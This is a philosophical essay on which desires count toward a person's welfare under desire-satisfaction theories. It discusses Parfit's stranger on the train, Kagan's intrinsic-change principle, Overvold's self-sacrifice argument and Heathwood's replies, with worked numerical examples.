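# Which desires count toward a person's welfare: scope restrictions in desire-satisfaction theories, and what they mean for digital minds

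## What does it mean to say that welfare is getting what you want?

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Desire-satisfaction theories, which are among the leading accounts of welfare, hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Callicles, a character who argues against Socrates in Plato's work, voices an early version of the idea, but Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* says it took root only in the twentieth century, perhaps most deeply among economists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* attributes this largely to problems of measurement. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed, so economists came to treat welfare as the satisfaction of the preferences that choices reveal.

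People also want many things that seem to have nothing to do with their own good. They want a stranger to recover, or a war on another continent to end. If welfare just is getting what one wants, these outcomes benefit everyone who wanted them, including people who never learn of them. Most philosophers find that hard to believe, and many respond with a scope restriction, a rule that counts only some desires toward welfare. Philosophers disagree about which restriction is right and whether the theory needs one at all.

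### Good for someone

The words "for the person who lives it" separate welfare from other kinds of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, without being good for the donor. Lukas (2010) gives an extreme example in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*. A man who enslaved everyone on earth purely to enhance his own welfare might have a life that is excellent for him, and we can say so without approving of him.

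Welfare also differs from whatever brings it about. As Heathwood points out in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, house fires generally leave people worse off and clean water leaves them better off, but they do this by causing other things that are good or bad in themselves for a person. Philosophers call the water instrumentally good and the good things it ultimately leads to intrinsically good. A theory of welfare is about what is intrinsically good or bad for a person. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best*, sorted the candidates into three families, and his classification is now standard. Hedonists hold that pleasure and the absence of pain are intrinsically good for people. Desire theorists hold that satisfied desires are. Objective list theorists hold that things such as knowledge or being a good parent are, whether or not people want them.

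### The unrestricted theory

The simplest desire theory counts every desire, whatever it is about. Parfit named it the Unrestricted Theory in order to reject it. Lukas, who defends it, breaks it into three theses:

1. Every satisfaction of a desire is intrinsically good for the person who has the desire, and every frustration is intrinsically bad for that person.
2. The value of a satisfaction equals the strength of the desire. The value of a frustration is minus the strength of the desire.
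3. The value of a life, or of any part of a life, is the sum of the values of the satisfactions and frustrations in it.

(Other desire theorists keep the first thesis and replace the sum with some other rule for combining the values.)

Suppose a novelist wants to finish her book (strength 6), wants her colleagues to respect her (strength 5), and wants Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue (strength 1). The last desire is one of Lukas's examples. She finishes the book, her colleagues despise her but hide it perfectly, and Napoleon's favourite colour was blue. Her welfare is 6 − 5 + 1 = 2. If her colleagues had respected her, it would have been 12, so satisfying a frustrated desire raises welfare by twice the desire's strength. If Napoleon's favourite colour had been green, her welfare would be 0, though she would never have noticed the difference.

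The unit of strength is arbitrary, since doubling all the numbers changes no comparison, but we still need an account of where the strengths come from. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, describes two views. Many economists start with rankings alone and derive strengths from choices between gambles. Suppose Angela likes orange juice best, then apple juice, then water, and is indifferent between apple juice for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of orange juice and a two-thirds chance of water. Then her preference for orange juice over apple juice is twice as strong as her preference for apple juice over water. Many philosophers, including Barrett, prefer to treat strength as a basic psychological fact that doesn't have to be derived from choices.

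A desire is satisfied when what the person wants to be so is so. The word "satisfaction" can mislead, because the person doesn't have to feel content or even believe that they got what they wanted. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025), an overview for general readers, gives the same warning. Lukas wants people in the 29th century to flourish, and on his view that desire is already either satisfied or frustrated, although he doesn't know which.

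On Lukas's account, the combination of wanting something and its being so is good for a person, not the thing wanted by itself. The fact that blue was Napoleon's favourite colour does nothing for people who do not care about it. We can therefore raise someone's welfare either by changing the world to fit their desires or by changing their desires to fit the world, and Lukas accepts both.

Desire-satisfaction theorists commonly count only intrinsic desires, meaning desires for something for its own sake, and leave out instrumental desires, meaning desires for something as a means to something else. They often do this without argument. Heathwood introduces the restriction with the case of a woman who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a ski trip planned. The snow falls, but she has had to cancel the trip, so getting what she wanted does her no good. He also notes that the restriction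 may exclude too much. A father who wants to see top marks on his son's report card, and sees them, has plausibly benefited, though he may want the marks only for what they will lead to.

### Why anyone would believe it

Most of the theory's appeal comes from cases that seem to count against hedonism. In the most famous, from *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines a device that stimulates the brain to produce any experience a person might like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The user floats in a tank, unaware of being there. Nozick thought we would not plug in for life, and gave three reasons. We want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, and he thought someone floating in a tank is no sort of person at all. We also want contact with a reality that people did not make.

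Desire theorists can explain why a sufficiently pleasant life in the tank is not better than a life outside it, even though it would be better if pleasure were all that mattered. The person in the tank wanted to write a novel and has not written one, so that desire is frustrated, even if the person believes it is satisfied.

The other stock case is the deceived businessman. He dies believing that his family loved him and everyone around him respected him, but his wife was unfaithful and the others were using him. Philosophers usually credit the case to Thomas Nagel, whose *Death* (1970) describes a man betrayed by his friends and despised by people who are polite to his face. Later writers, including Shelly Kagan, added the business details. Kagan compared two businessmen with identical experiences, only one of whom was deceived. Most people judge that the deceived man had the worse life,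 but hedonists have to call the two lives equal. On the unrestricted theory, it was bad for the deceived man that his strongest desires were frustrated, whether or not he found out.

Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, argues that the case of the deceived businessman proves very little. The deceived and undeceived lives contain the same pleasures, so choosing the undeceived life adds honesty without losing any pleasure. Even someone almost certain of hedonism should choose it, in case hedonism is false. Weijers builds a fairer test in which honesty would mean less pleasure. Jenny loves talking about atheism with her husband Fred, who has secretly become religious and, because of his new faith, treats her better than before. She dies happier than she would have been with an honest Fred. It is much less obvious that deception made Jenny's life worse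 for her than that it made the businessman's life worse for him. This objection doesn't apply to the experience machine, which already involves a choice between extra pleasure and reality.

Even if both cases refute hedonism, they do not establish a desire theory. Nozick himself rejected that inference, writing in *The Examined Life* (1989) that connection with reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that we desire it because it matters. An objective list theorist can say the same. Desire theories in particular attract people for a further reason, which Heathwood traces to Peter Railton. It is hard to believe that we benefit someone by giving her things that do not appeal to her and never will. On this view, contact with reality would be good for most of us because most of us want it.

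### The price of breadth

The problem is that the desire account's explanation of the businessman's case also applies to very different desires. His wife's infidelity counted against him, though it never affected his experience, simply because he had a desire about it. But Lukas can want the total number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and nothing in the three theses distinguishes that desire from the businessman's. They also allow a desire for the recovery of a stranger met once on a train to count, which is the example that made the problem famous. James Griffin, writing in the 1980s, called the breadth of the desire account both its attraction and its great flaw. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing, welfare, utility and quality of life* reports some philosophers' fear that if a benefit need not affect experience, absurdly many things will count as improving a life.

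Philosophers call this the scope problem. In Barrett's formulation, it is the problem that certain desires which are perfectly sensible and worthwhile seem to have objects outside the scope of the desirer's own welfare. A theorist who hopes to keep the businessman and lose the atoms needs to limit the theory somewhere, and there are four places to do it:

- what a desire is about, for instance by counting only desires about one's own life;
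- what must hold when the desire is satisfied, for instance that the person knows of it, or still has the desire at the time;
- how the person came to have the desire, for instance by counting only desires that would survive full information;
- whether the thing desired is worth wanting.

The choice changes the novelist's total. If only desires about her own life count, her desire about Napoleon drops out, which leaves 6 − 5 = 1. If instead satisfactions and frustrations count only when she knows of them, her colleagues' hidden contempt drops out as well, which leaves 6. The scope problem is a dispute about these two kinds of limit, on the object of a desire and on the conditions of its satisfaction. Requirements of full information and worth address other problems. Barrett treats knowledge and timing separately, but Heathwood considers a knowledge requirement as a possible solution to the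 same cases.

Informed-desire theories are meant to deal with desires that rest on mistakes. Heathwood describes a man craving a slice of cherry pie who does not know that he has become severely allergic to cherries. An informed-desire theorist says that what is good for him is what he would want if he knew and vividly appreciated all the facts, and he would then presumably not want the pie. Heathwood thinks the simple theory can handle the case without this amendment. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man, to the extent that he wants it, but bad for him overall because the illness will frustrate so many of his other desires. Either way, full information does not make people stop caring about remote things. It might end Lukas's interest in Napoleon's tastes, but it would not stop anyone from wanting a war to end or someone else's life to go well. Barrett gives these as examples of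 desires that a well-informed and rational person can have, and can justify with reasons, even though their objects seem to lie outside that person's own welfare. Griffin makes the point with Leonardo, who had an informed desire that humans fly, although the Wright brothers do not seem to have made his life go better.

A test of worth is meant to solve a different problem, that of worthless desires. The classic example is John Rawls's talented man whose one aim is to count the blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. In Parfit's retelling, the man knows that he could do great and useful work in applied mathematics instead, and still prefers to count grass. Some desire theorists accept that this could be the best life for him, and add that we can still find it wasteful on moral or aesthetic grounds. Others hope that he would lose interest in the grass if he were fully informed.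 Heathwood sees no reason why he must, and reports the suspicion that those who expect him to are already assuming that counting grass is not good to do. Anyone who assumes that has given up the desire theory, because it implies that some things are good or bad for us whatever we want.

Barrett shows that a desire can be about a person's own life without being worthwhile, and vice versa. The desire to have exactly 92 friends is about the person's own life, but it is pointless. The desire for a war to end is as worthwhile as a desire can be, so it would pass a test of worth, and the person who has it would still benefit from a peace that he or she never hears about.

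## What does the case of the stranger on the train show?

The best-known case against the unrestricted theory comes from Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and when the stranger later recovers, Parfit never hears of it. On the unrestricted theory, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.

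As Heathwood points out, this version contains no train. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* is an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the train comes from earlier in that book. Parfit describes a journey on which a woman tells him her life's ambitions and how she views her chances. By the end he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire will not last. He first uses the case to make a point about time. His desire for her success is not conditional on his still having it later, whereas someone who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like swimming then. He applies the case to welfare only in another appendix, where he denies that her success is good for him if he never learns of it. Later writers, including Barrett, put the sick stranger on the train.

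James Griffin used almost the same example in a book that Parfit had seen in manuscript. Griffin hears a stranger on a train describe his ambitions, forms a strong and well-informed desire that the stranger succeed, and never hears of him again. The trouble, Griffin wrote, is that "one's desires spread themselves so widely over the world" that many of their objects could not plausibly affect one's own well-being.

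In Shelly Kagan's version, which doesn't involve sympathy, someone wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, and it is. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, agrees with Kagan that this does the person no good. But people may be reacting to the desire being rather pointless. The stranger on the train is a better test because a cure is clearly worth wanting.

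### The argument

Lukas sets out the objection as an argument with two premises:

1. If the unrestricted theory is true, it is intrinsically good for Parfit if his desire about the stranger is satisfied, and intrinsically bad for him if it is frustrated.
2. It would not be intrinsically good for Parfit if the desire were satisfied, or intrinsically bad for him if it were frustrated.

It follows that the unrestricted theory is false. Nobody disputes that the theory implies that the cure benefits Parfit, so the argument depends on the claim that it does him no good. Some philosophers treat that claim as self-evident. Lukas does not, but he considers a tempting reason to accept it: the cure has nothing to do with Parfit, since it does not affect him and could have happened if he had never existed. Lukas grants all this but thinks it doesn't count against the theory. On the unrestricted theory,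 the good thing is the combination of Parfit's wanting the stranger to be cured and the stranger's being cured, and that combination clearly involves Parfit.

Parfit explains why someone might feel pushed into accepting that the woman's success benefits us. Suppose we believe that it is always irrational to do what we know will be worse for ourselves. It does not seem irrational, though, to go to some trouble for the woman on the train. To keep both beliefs, we have to say that her success is in our own interest. Parfit would rather give up the first belief. We can then say that it is rational to help her even if doing so is worse for us. This doesn't prove that her success does us no good, but it removes one motive for insisting that it does.

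### Taking the case apart

Suppose the verdict is right, and Parfit gains nothing. We still don't know why. Barrett complains that some of the standard cases run several issues together, and Lukas adds more of them on purpose, to make the desire look as irrelevant as he can. In his version Parfit's desire is mild and he soon forgets it. He never wants to help with the cure or to learn whether it happened, and he is dead by the time it does. Any of these features might be what makes the cure irrelevant, and each suggests a different repair:

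- **The object does not involve Parfit.** A theorist who blames this will count only desires that concern the desirer, either because they are about his life or because he has them for his own sake.
- **Parfit never learns of the cure.** The repair is to require that he be aware of it.
- **The desire has lapsed.** The repair is to count a satisfaction only if he still has the desire when he gets what he wanted.
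- **Parfit did nothing to bring the cure about.** The repair is to count only the aims that a person actually pursues.
- **The desire is slight.** In that case the theory needs no repair. Parfit gains a little, and we overlook it, which is roughly what Lukas believes.

We can test these explanations by changing the features and seeing whether the verdict changes too.

Parfit wrote that he *strongly* wanted the stranger to recover, and Lukas made the desire mild. The strong version is the better test. On the unrestricted theory, a desire of strength 1 makes a difference of 2 between the stranger's recovery and the stranger's death, which we could easily mistake for no difference. A desire of strength 8 makes a difference of 16, while the novelist would have gained only 10 if her colleagues had respected her. It is hard to believe that a cure she never learns about could be worth more to her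 than that. Forrester makes a similar point with a deranged physicist who is passionately committed to there being a prime number of atoms in the universe, and who runs experiments to try to bring this about. If the number is prime, which he could never find out, a theory that measures benefit by commitment implies that he has gained a great deal, but Forrester thinks he has gained nothing.

Kagan's example of wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime helps test whether Parfit's desire about the stranger is irrelevant to welfare only because it has lapsed. The number is either prime or not while the person has the desire, so the desire can't lapse before it is satisfied or frustrated. As Lukas observes, people who find Parfit's desire irrelevant will surely find this one irrelevant too, so lapsing can't be the whole explanation.

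The role of effort is harder to isolate. One of Parfit's strongest desires is that Venice never be destroyed. Suppose a flood destroys it after his death. Parfit finds a theory that counts only desires about one's own life more plausible than the unrestricted theory. On this restricted theory, the flood is not bad for him if he merely wanted the city to survive, but it is bad for him if he spent fifty years trying to save it, because his life's work was in vain. He thinks this last claim is defensible, but so is its denial.

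Lukas doubts that effort makes such a difference. In his variant, the stranger's cure becomes one of Parfit's central goals. Parfit offers the stranger some encouraging words, then chokes to death while enrolling in medical school. Years later the stranger remembers the words, comes out of a suicidal depression, takes his medicine and recovers. Parfit has helped to bring about what he wanted, but Lukas sees no reason why anyone who denied that Parfit benefits in the original case should accept that he benefits here.

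People who are moved by the Venice case might not be troubled by this, since a few kind words are much less than fifty years of work. But the Venice case is also hard to interpret, because someone who works for a result usually wants to be the one who brings it about, and that is a desire about himself. When Parfit develops the case, he gives himself two desires, that Venice be saved and that he be one of its saviours. If we think the flood is worse for the man who worked, we can't tell whether the work or the extra desire is responsible.

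### When the news arrives

Barrett and Forrester disagree about the case in which the desirer learns of the cure. Barrett supposes that he has wanted the stranger to recover ever since they met on a train many years ago, and that he hears of the recovery when it happens. It still doesn't seem to him that he is better off simply because the desire is satisfied. If he is right, neither ignorance nor a lapsed desire explains the original verdict. Forrester thinks we do become better off when we learn that the stranger has recovered, and even when we learn that the number of atoms is prime. He asks us to think of the relief or satisfaction we would feel.

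Barrett and Forrester may disagree less than it appears. Barrett asks whether the satisfied desire benefits him, whereas Forrester appeals to a feeling. Relief is pleasant, and almost every theory of welfare can count it as a benefit, so Barrett can agree that the news does us some good. To find out whether the satisfied desire adds anything, we need to compare two people who hear the same news and feel the same relief, when one of them has been misinformed and the stranger in fact died. If they are equally well off, only the relief benefited them. If the person who heard the truth is better off, the recovery itself counts once it is known. Forrester is committed to the second answer because he thinks false beliefs give us only "ersatz well-being". But he defends it with the experience machine and with self-deception, where the desires are mostly about a person's own life. It is less obvious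 that the truth about a stranger makes one person better off than the other.

Heathwood's example of sports fans challenges Barrett's verdict. These fans want their team to win as strongly as they want many things in their own lives. The victory, like the cure, happens to other people, and as in Barrett's variant, the fan's desire lasts and the fan knows the result. Yet Heathwood thinks the victory is a good thing in the fan's life, and that a desire theory should count it. Anyone who agrees with both Barrett and Heathwood has to find a relevant difference between caring about a team and caring about a stranger.

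Forrester describes another case in which the desirer is ignorant, but this time the desire is about his own life. An author in a repressive country wants nothing more than for others in his field to read his book. A friend smuggles the manuscript out and publishes it abroad, where it is very well received, but the author never hears about it. Forrester thinks this author doesn't benefit either. He concludes that ignorance explains both cases, since neither the author nor Parfit knows that he got what he wanted. He admits that intuition alone can't settle the matter.

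Many people have the opposite intuition about a case of Joel Feinberg's that Lukas retells. Judy spends thirty years building up an institution, partly for the good it does and partly for her own glory. A month before her death it collapses and she is disgraced, but her friends hide this from her and she dies without knowing. Many people would say that her life went worse for her. But Judy and the author are alike in the respects that matter here, since both gave years to a project that was central to their lives and neither learned how it turned out. If ignorance cancels his gain, it should also cancel her loss and the deceived businessman's. Someone could hold that unknown failures harm us even though unknown successes do not benefit us, but this view would need its own defence. Without one, people who think that the businessman had the worse life should not use ignorance to explain the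 verdict about the stranger.

### Must a benefit change the person?

So far the argument has rested on reactions to cases, and the reactions differ. Kagan (1992), in *The Limits of Well-Being*, offers a general principle instead. It depends on the difference between intrinsic and relational properties. A person's height is intrinsic. Being someone's neighbour is relational, since you can stop being a neighbour because the other person moves away, without any change in you. Kagan's argument runs roughly as follows:

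1. To increase someone's welfare is to give that person an ultimate benefit, not just a means to one.
2. An ultimate benefit to a person must alter the person's intrinsic properties.
3. A person simply is a body and a mind.
4. So any change in welfare must involve a change in the person's body or mind.

(The journal misprinted the third step as the claim that a person is a collection of mental states, and corrected it in an *Erratum*. The difference matters, because on the misprinted version a change in someone's body could not count by itself.)

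Kagan writes that if nothing changes in a person, "there would be nothing in it for him". Parfit never hears of the stranger's recovery, so it leaves Parfit's body and mind unchanged. If Kagan is right, we can explain why the recovery doesn't benefit Parfit without asking what his desire was about. According to Lukas, Kagan admits that he has no argument for the principle but finds it "overwhelmingly plausible".

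Desire theorists can't easily use Kagan's principle to exclude the desire about the stranger. The businessman's body and mind are also the same whether or not his colleagues despise him, so the principle implies that their hidden contempt could not make him worse off. The principle also conflicts with Forrester's view. A person who hears the truth about the stranger and a person who hears a falsehood may be in the same internal condition, yet Forrester must say that only one of them benefits from the recovery. Kagan's principle therefore leads away from desire theories altogether, towards theories on which only the condition of our minds and bodies matters, rather than separating relevant desires from irrelevant ones.

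Lukas replies with two possible worlds that differ by a single atom. The total number of atoms is prime in world A but not in world B, and in both worlds he wants it to be prime. On the unrestricted theory, he has a better life in A. Kagan's principle rules this out because the extra atom is not inside him, so his body and mind are the same in both worlds.

Lukas accepts that welfare depends on intrinsic properties, but he thinks they are the intrinsic properties of a life rather than of a person. A person is probably a physical object, whereas a life is more like an event. To show the difference, he asks you to imagine an exact duplicate of yourself who is the only inhabitant of another world. The duplicate shares all your intrinsic properties. But you may have children and a house, which the duplicate lacks, and you are reading, which the duplicate only thinks it is doing. Your lives therefore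 differ, so some merely relational properties of a person are intrinsic to that person's life. Lukas thinks that a full account of someone's life should include what the person wanted and whether those desires were satisfied. If so, his life in world A has an intrinsic property that his life in world B lacks.

Kagan can accept much of this. He remarks in a footnote that a life, unlike a person, does not seem to consist only of facts about a body and a mind, so being well-off might differ from having a life that goes well. In *Me and My Life*, Kagan (1994) argues that these are different concepts. He could then say that Lukas's life goes better in world A, although Lukas himself is no better off. He could also say that the businessman was well-off but had a life that went badly, which makes Kagan's verdict on that case easier to accept.

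Kagan acknowledges that the less welfare includes, the less it may matter, and that people may often do better to pursue goods outside it. In a blog post, *Welfare and the Good Life* (2005), Richard Chappell asks what the point of narrowing welfare in this way would be. If he accepted the change, he would go on promoting everything he used to call welfare under another name. He later added that Kagan's argument equivocates on what it is to "affect" someone. One way to develop this charge is to point out that if affecting people just means making things better or worse for them, every benefit trivially affects the person who receives it. But that does not support Kagan's much stronger claim that every benefit changes the person's intrinsic properties. Kagan admits he has no argument for this claim, so people who do not already find it plausible have little reason to accept it.

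Lukas's account is also incomplete, since he concedes that he can't say exactly what makes up the intrinsic character of a life. The duplicate shows that some relations belong to a life, but the persuasive examples are children and houses, which we deal with every day. A biographer would certainly mention that Lukas longed for a prime number of atoms, but it is much less clear that she would leave out part of his life if she didn't report the number. Even if she would, this would show only that his lives in the two worlds differ, not that one is better for him. By his own account, being in St. Louis is also an intrinsic property of his life, and that alone does not make it good for him.

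## Should only desires that require the person's own existence count?

In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, published four years before Parfit's case of the stranger, Overvold (1980) found a different problem with counting every desire. Several philosophers, including Richard Brandt, had identified a person's self-interest with what that person would most want to do, all things considered, if fully informed. Overvold argued that if they were right, nobody could sacrifice their own interests.

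His example is a father who wants more than anything for his four sons to attend an expensive private college. The father is not rich, but he has a large life insurance policy. After thinking carefully, he kills himself and disguises his death as an accident, and his sons go on to live happy, rewarding lives. The theory implies that he did what was best for himself, because he did what he most wanted, knowing the consequences. Yet it seems obvious that he gave up his own good for theirs.

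### Why sacrifice seems impossible

Overvold sets three conditions for an act of self-sacrifice, which Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, summarises. The agent must expect to lose welfare. The act must be voluntary. And the agent must have had an alternative that he correctly believed to be more in his own interest. (Overvold admits in a note that this probably lets trivial losses count, whereas we usually keep the term for very large ones.) The argument then runs roughly as follows:

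1. The act most in a person's self-interest is the one he would most want to perform on full information.
2. When a person acts voluntarily, he does what he most wants to do.
3. Someone who sacrifices himself already knows what the act will cost him, and this is the fact most likely to have changed his mind.
4. So he does what he would most want to do on full information, which is what is most in his self-interest.
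5. So he had no alternative that was more in his interest, and his act was not a sacrifice.

The second step looks open to objection, because people sometimes act from duty rather than inclination. Overvold replies that he is using "want" broadly enough to cover any motive. In this sense, someone who acts from a sense of duty wants to do his duty.

Brandt accepted the criticism. He wrote in 1982 that to distinguish self-interest from self-sacrifice, there must be some desires whose satisfaction does not, as such, add to a person's welfare. He had already mentioned excluding altruistic desires in a 1979 book. Others made much the same complaint independently, including Amartya Sen, who in 1977 accused the desire theory of "definitional egoism" because it seems to make everyone an egoist by definition. But even if the argument shows that some desires must be excluded, we still need to know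 which ones.

### Overvold's test

Hedonists can account for self-sacrifice by defining it as a voluntary act that the agent correctly believes will bring him less pleasure than he could have had. Overvold considered this solution but rejected it because he thought that things like knowledge and achievement also make a person's life better. He instead kept the desire theory and restricted which desires count.

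On Overvold's account, an act is in someone's self-interest if and only if he would most want to perform it under two conditions. He must be fully aware of all the features and outcomes of the acts open to him, and he must be moved only by his rational desires and aversions for features or outcomes that logically could not obtain at a time *t* unless he existed at *t*. Overvold's reason is that anything that can happen whether or not a person exists appears to be logically irrelevant to that person's interest.

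The necessity has to be logical. Suppose a stranger will die unless I donate a kidney. My existence is then causally necessary for the cure, but there is no contradiction in the stranger's being cured without me, so my desire for the cure does not count. The test gives these results:

| What the person wants | Could it obtain at a time when the person does not exist? | Does the desire count? |
|---|---|---|
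| To eat a good meal | No | Yes |
| A stranger to be cured | Yes | No |
| Their child to succeed | Yes | No |
| To do their duty | No | Yes |
| To be famous after death | Yes | No |

The result about the child depends on the words "at *t*". Nobody can have a child without having existed at some time, but a child can succeed after the parent has died, as happens in the father's case. His desire for his sons' education therefore doesn't count toward his welfare. If we consider only his other desires, he would presumably have preferred to live. He knowingly gave up what was in his interest, and the excluded desire explains why.

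### What the test lets in

The row about duty is a problem for Overvold. Barrett, citing David Velleman, objects that the test counts a person's desire to do his duty as relevant to his welfare even when doing it requires a great sacrifice. A person cannot do his duty at a time when he does not exist, so the desire passes. Suppose a witness wants above all to do her duty, and testifies against a gang knowing that she will spend the rest of her life in hiding. Her strongest desire passes the test, so Overvold has to say that testifying was in her interest. The problem is worse because, in his broad sense of "want", everyone who acts from duty has such a desire. His argument against Brandt therefore works against his own theory whenever people sacrifice themselves out of duty.

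David Sobel makes a similar objection. Appel (2021) illustrates it in *Three Papers in Ethics* with George, who cuts down his parents' cherry tree and owns up, expecting to suffer badly for it. George cares about his own honesty, not honesty in general, so he would rather tell the truth himself than have five other people tell it. His desire therefore passes the test. Appel isn't sure that this is a counterexample, because someone who acts to preserve his own virtue seems to be acting for himself, which may not be self-sacrifice at all. But whether or not we call it self-sacrifice, and however we describe the witness's motives, it is hard to believe that she is better off in hiding than she would have been if she had kept quiet.

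Desires to help others are also a problem for this restriction. Mariqueo-Russell imagines wanting to help someone learn to ride a bike, and buying them the bike at considerable cost. The desire is partly about the helper and partly about the learner, but nobody can help at a time when they do not exist, so the whole desire counts under the restriction. It seems wrong that satisfying it would benefit the helper as much as satisfying any other equally strong desire about themselves.

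### What the test leaves out

In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) objects that Overvold's theory leaves out parents' desires for their children's success and sports fans' desires for their team to win.

Overvold accepts that events a person isn't involved in can affect her welfare by causing other things. If the victory makes the fan happy, it satisfies her desire to be happy, which counts because she can't be happy at a time when she doesn't exist. This answer covers the fan's case but not that of a mother who dies believing her daughter is flourishing when the daughter is miserable. The mother was as happy as she would have been if her belief had been true, so Overvold has to say that her daughter's misery did not make her life any worse for her. People who think the deceived businessman had the worse life will probably think the mother's life was made worse too.

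It isn't clear that the businessman's desire for the respect of the people around him passes the test, because people can also respect the dead. The same is true of the novelist's desire for her colleagues' respect. If we use the test to filter the desires in Lukas's sum, her desire about Napoleon drops out, as it should, but so does her desire for respect, which her colleagues' hidden contempt frustrates, and her total rises from 2 to 6. A defender of the test could say that she really wants to be respected *while she is alive*, which does require her existence. But someone could also want the stranger to be cured while he himself is alive, and that desire would pass too.

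Appel tries to show that the line is in the wrong place by comparing pairs of desires. A lawyer cares deeply about one of her firm's two pro bono cases but leaves it to a colleague who specialises in that area of law. She takes the other, which hardly matters to her. If only desires that involve her count, she benefits from winning the case she barely cares about but not from her colleague's victory. Appel suggests supposing that she never learns the outcomes, so that her pleasure at the good news doesn't affect our judgment. But this also makes the colleague's victory more like the stranger's recovery, and anyone who thinks the recovery does Parfit no good may say the same of the victory.

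Overvold could accommodate posthumous goods by dropping the words "at *t*" and requiring only that the person exist at some time. A novelist's posthumous fame would then count, because nobody could admire her novels if she had never existed to write them. (Parfit's Success Theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, also allows for goods after death.) But the father's desire would then count too, since his sons could not have been *his* sons if he had never existed. His death would again be in his interest, so the restriction would no longer explain the case for which Overvold introduced it.

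### Explaining sacrifice without a restriction

Overvold's argument assumes that what a fully informed person most wants now is what is best for that person. A desire theorist can reject this and still count every desire. Hooker (1986), in *Why Should I Be Moral?*, describes a student, Catherine, whose strong desire to learn makes her free time at university rewarding but also leads her to attend so many extra lectures that she sometimes makes herself ill. On these occasions she does what she wants, but the satisfaction she gets from the last few lectures doesn't make up for the other desires she could have satisfied. Hooker concludes that strong desires can be good for us on the whole even though they sometimes lead us to do what is worse for us. Catherine is not sacrificing herself for anyone, but if we count desires over a whole life, her strongest desire can conflict with her interest,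 which Overvold thought a desire theorist could not allow.

Heathwood develops this into a full reply. (He notes that Hooker, in a 1996 paper, seems to accept Overvold's argument and then alludes to something like this reply.) Heathwood distinguishes two kinds of desire theory. On the first, the best life for a person is the one he ranks highest among those open to him, which makes sacrifice impossible. On the second, we add up the satisfactions and frustrations that each life would contain, including those of desires he does not have yet, and sacrifice remains possible.

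Suppose the father's desire for his sons' education has a strength of 20. If he dies, that desire is satisfied, but his last moments contain frustrations worth −5, so this life scores 15. If he lives, the desire is frustrated and he has spells of guilt, but he gets over them. The many other things he comes to want and get leave him with a balance of 100 before we subtract the 20, so the longer life scores 80. He prefers the life that scores 15, so he makes a sacrifice. His sons' education still counts as a benefit to him, but he loses much more than he gains.

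Heathwood argues that a fully informed person could prefer the life with less satisfaction. Someone might object that if that life attracts him at all, it must satisfy some of his desires. Heathwood replies that we can know vividly what we will want in the future without being moved by it now, as when people put off going to the dentist. To show that this need not be weakness of will, he imagines an evil genius who offers a good Samaritan a choice between two lives. In the first, she lives in decadence and enjoys it, while everyone else is miserable and she doesn't mind. In the second, she toils and hates it, while everyone else flourishes and she doesn't care. She can see that the first life contains far more satisfaction, but she chooses the second because she is benevolent *now*.

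The second kind of theory also has an advantage unrelated to sacrifice. People's preferences among whole lives change over time. If those preferences determine how good a life is, the same life can be good overall relative to one year and bad overall relative to another. Heathwood finds this unintelligible, no more sensible than asking how long a life was relative to a particular time. The second kind of theory avoids this problem because the total of satisfactions and frustrations in a whole life is the same relative to every time.

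The reply shows that sacrifice is possible under the theory, but not that the right acts count as sacrifices. If the father's desire had a strength of 60 instead of 20, dying would score 55 and living 40, so dying would be in his interest. The more he cares about his sons' education, the less he sacrifices by dying for it, until he sacrifices nothing. Most of us would not describe devoted parents this way.

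### The last slice of pizza

Counting future desires helps in the father's case because he loses his whole future. Heathwood also considers Alice, who badly wants to go dancing with her friends but spends Friday evening at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. The rest of her life will be the same either way. She seems to want most to be at the soup kitchen, so she appears to get more satisfaction there.

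Heathwood answers that this doesn't follow, because how good the disco would have been for Alice depends on the desires she would have had *at the disco*. She might have wanted to hear each song and thought less and less about the soup kitchen. If so, the disco would have been better for her, and she makes a sacrifice by skipping it. If instead she would have spent the whole evening wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he no longer finds it intuitive that she would have been better off dancing.

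Appel agrees that in this second version Alice does what is best for her, but he still thinks she acts self-sacrificially. He concludes that self-sacrifice depends on a person's motives and does not require a net loss of welfare. Connie Rosati had also denied that it requires a net loss, though she thinks the person must give up something closely tied to who they are. If a net loss is not required, Overvold's argument fails at its last step, because an act could be a sacrifice even if no alternative was better for the agent. But if the father's desire had a strength of 60, the theory would still imply that his death was the best thing for him, and calling it a sacrifice would not make that any more believable.

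In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (2019), Heathwood describes a case that he thinks the appeal to future desires cannot handle. You and a good friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you're too full to eat it, so your friend does. You crave the slice all evening, but you wouldn't change your choice, because you regard it as right and selfless. Eating the slice would have had no bad effects on you. Giving it up doesn't deprive you of any later satisfactions, since you will still go for walks and see films as before.

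If your craving has a strength of 6 and your desire that your friend have the slice has a strength of 8, giving it up scores 8 − 6 = 2, and eating it would have scored 6 − 8 = −2. The theory implies that giving up the slice was better for you, but it seems that you went without something for your friend's sake. Heathwood could give his answer about Alice again, because the case doesn't specify what you would have wanted if you had eaten the slice, and perhaps your concern for your friend would have faded with the first bite. But if we add that it would not have faded, it still seems that you would have had a better evening with the pizza.

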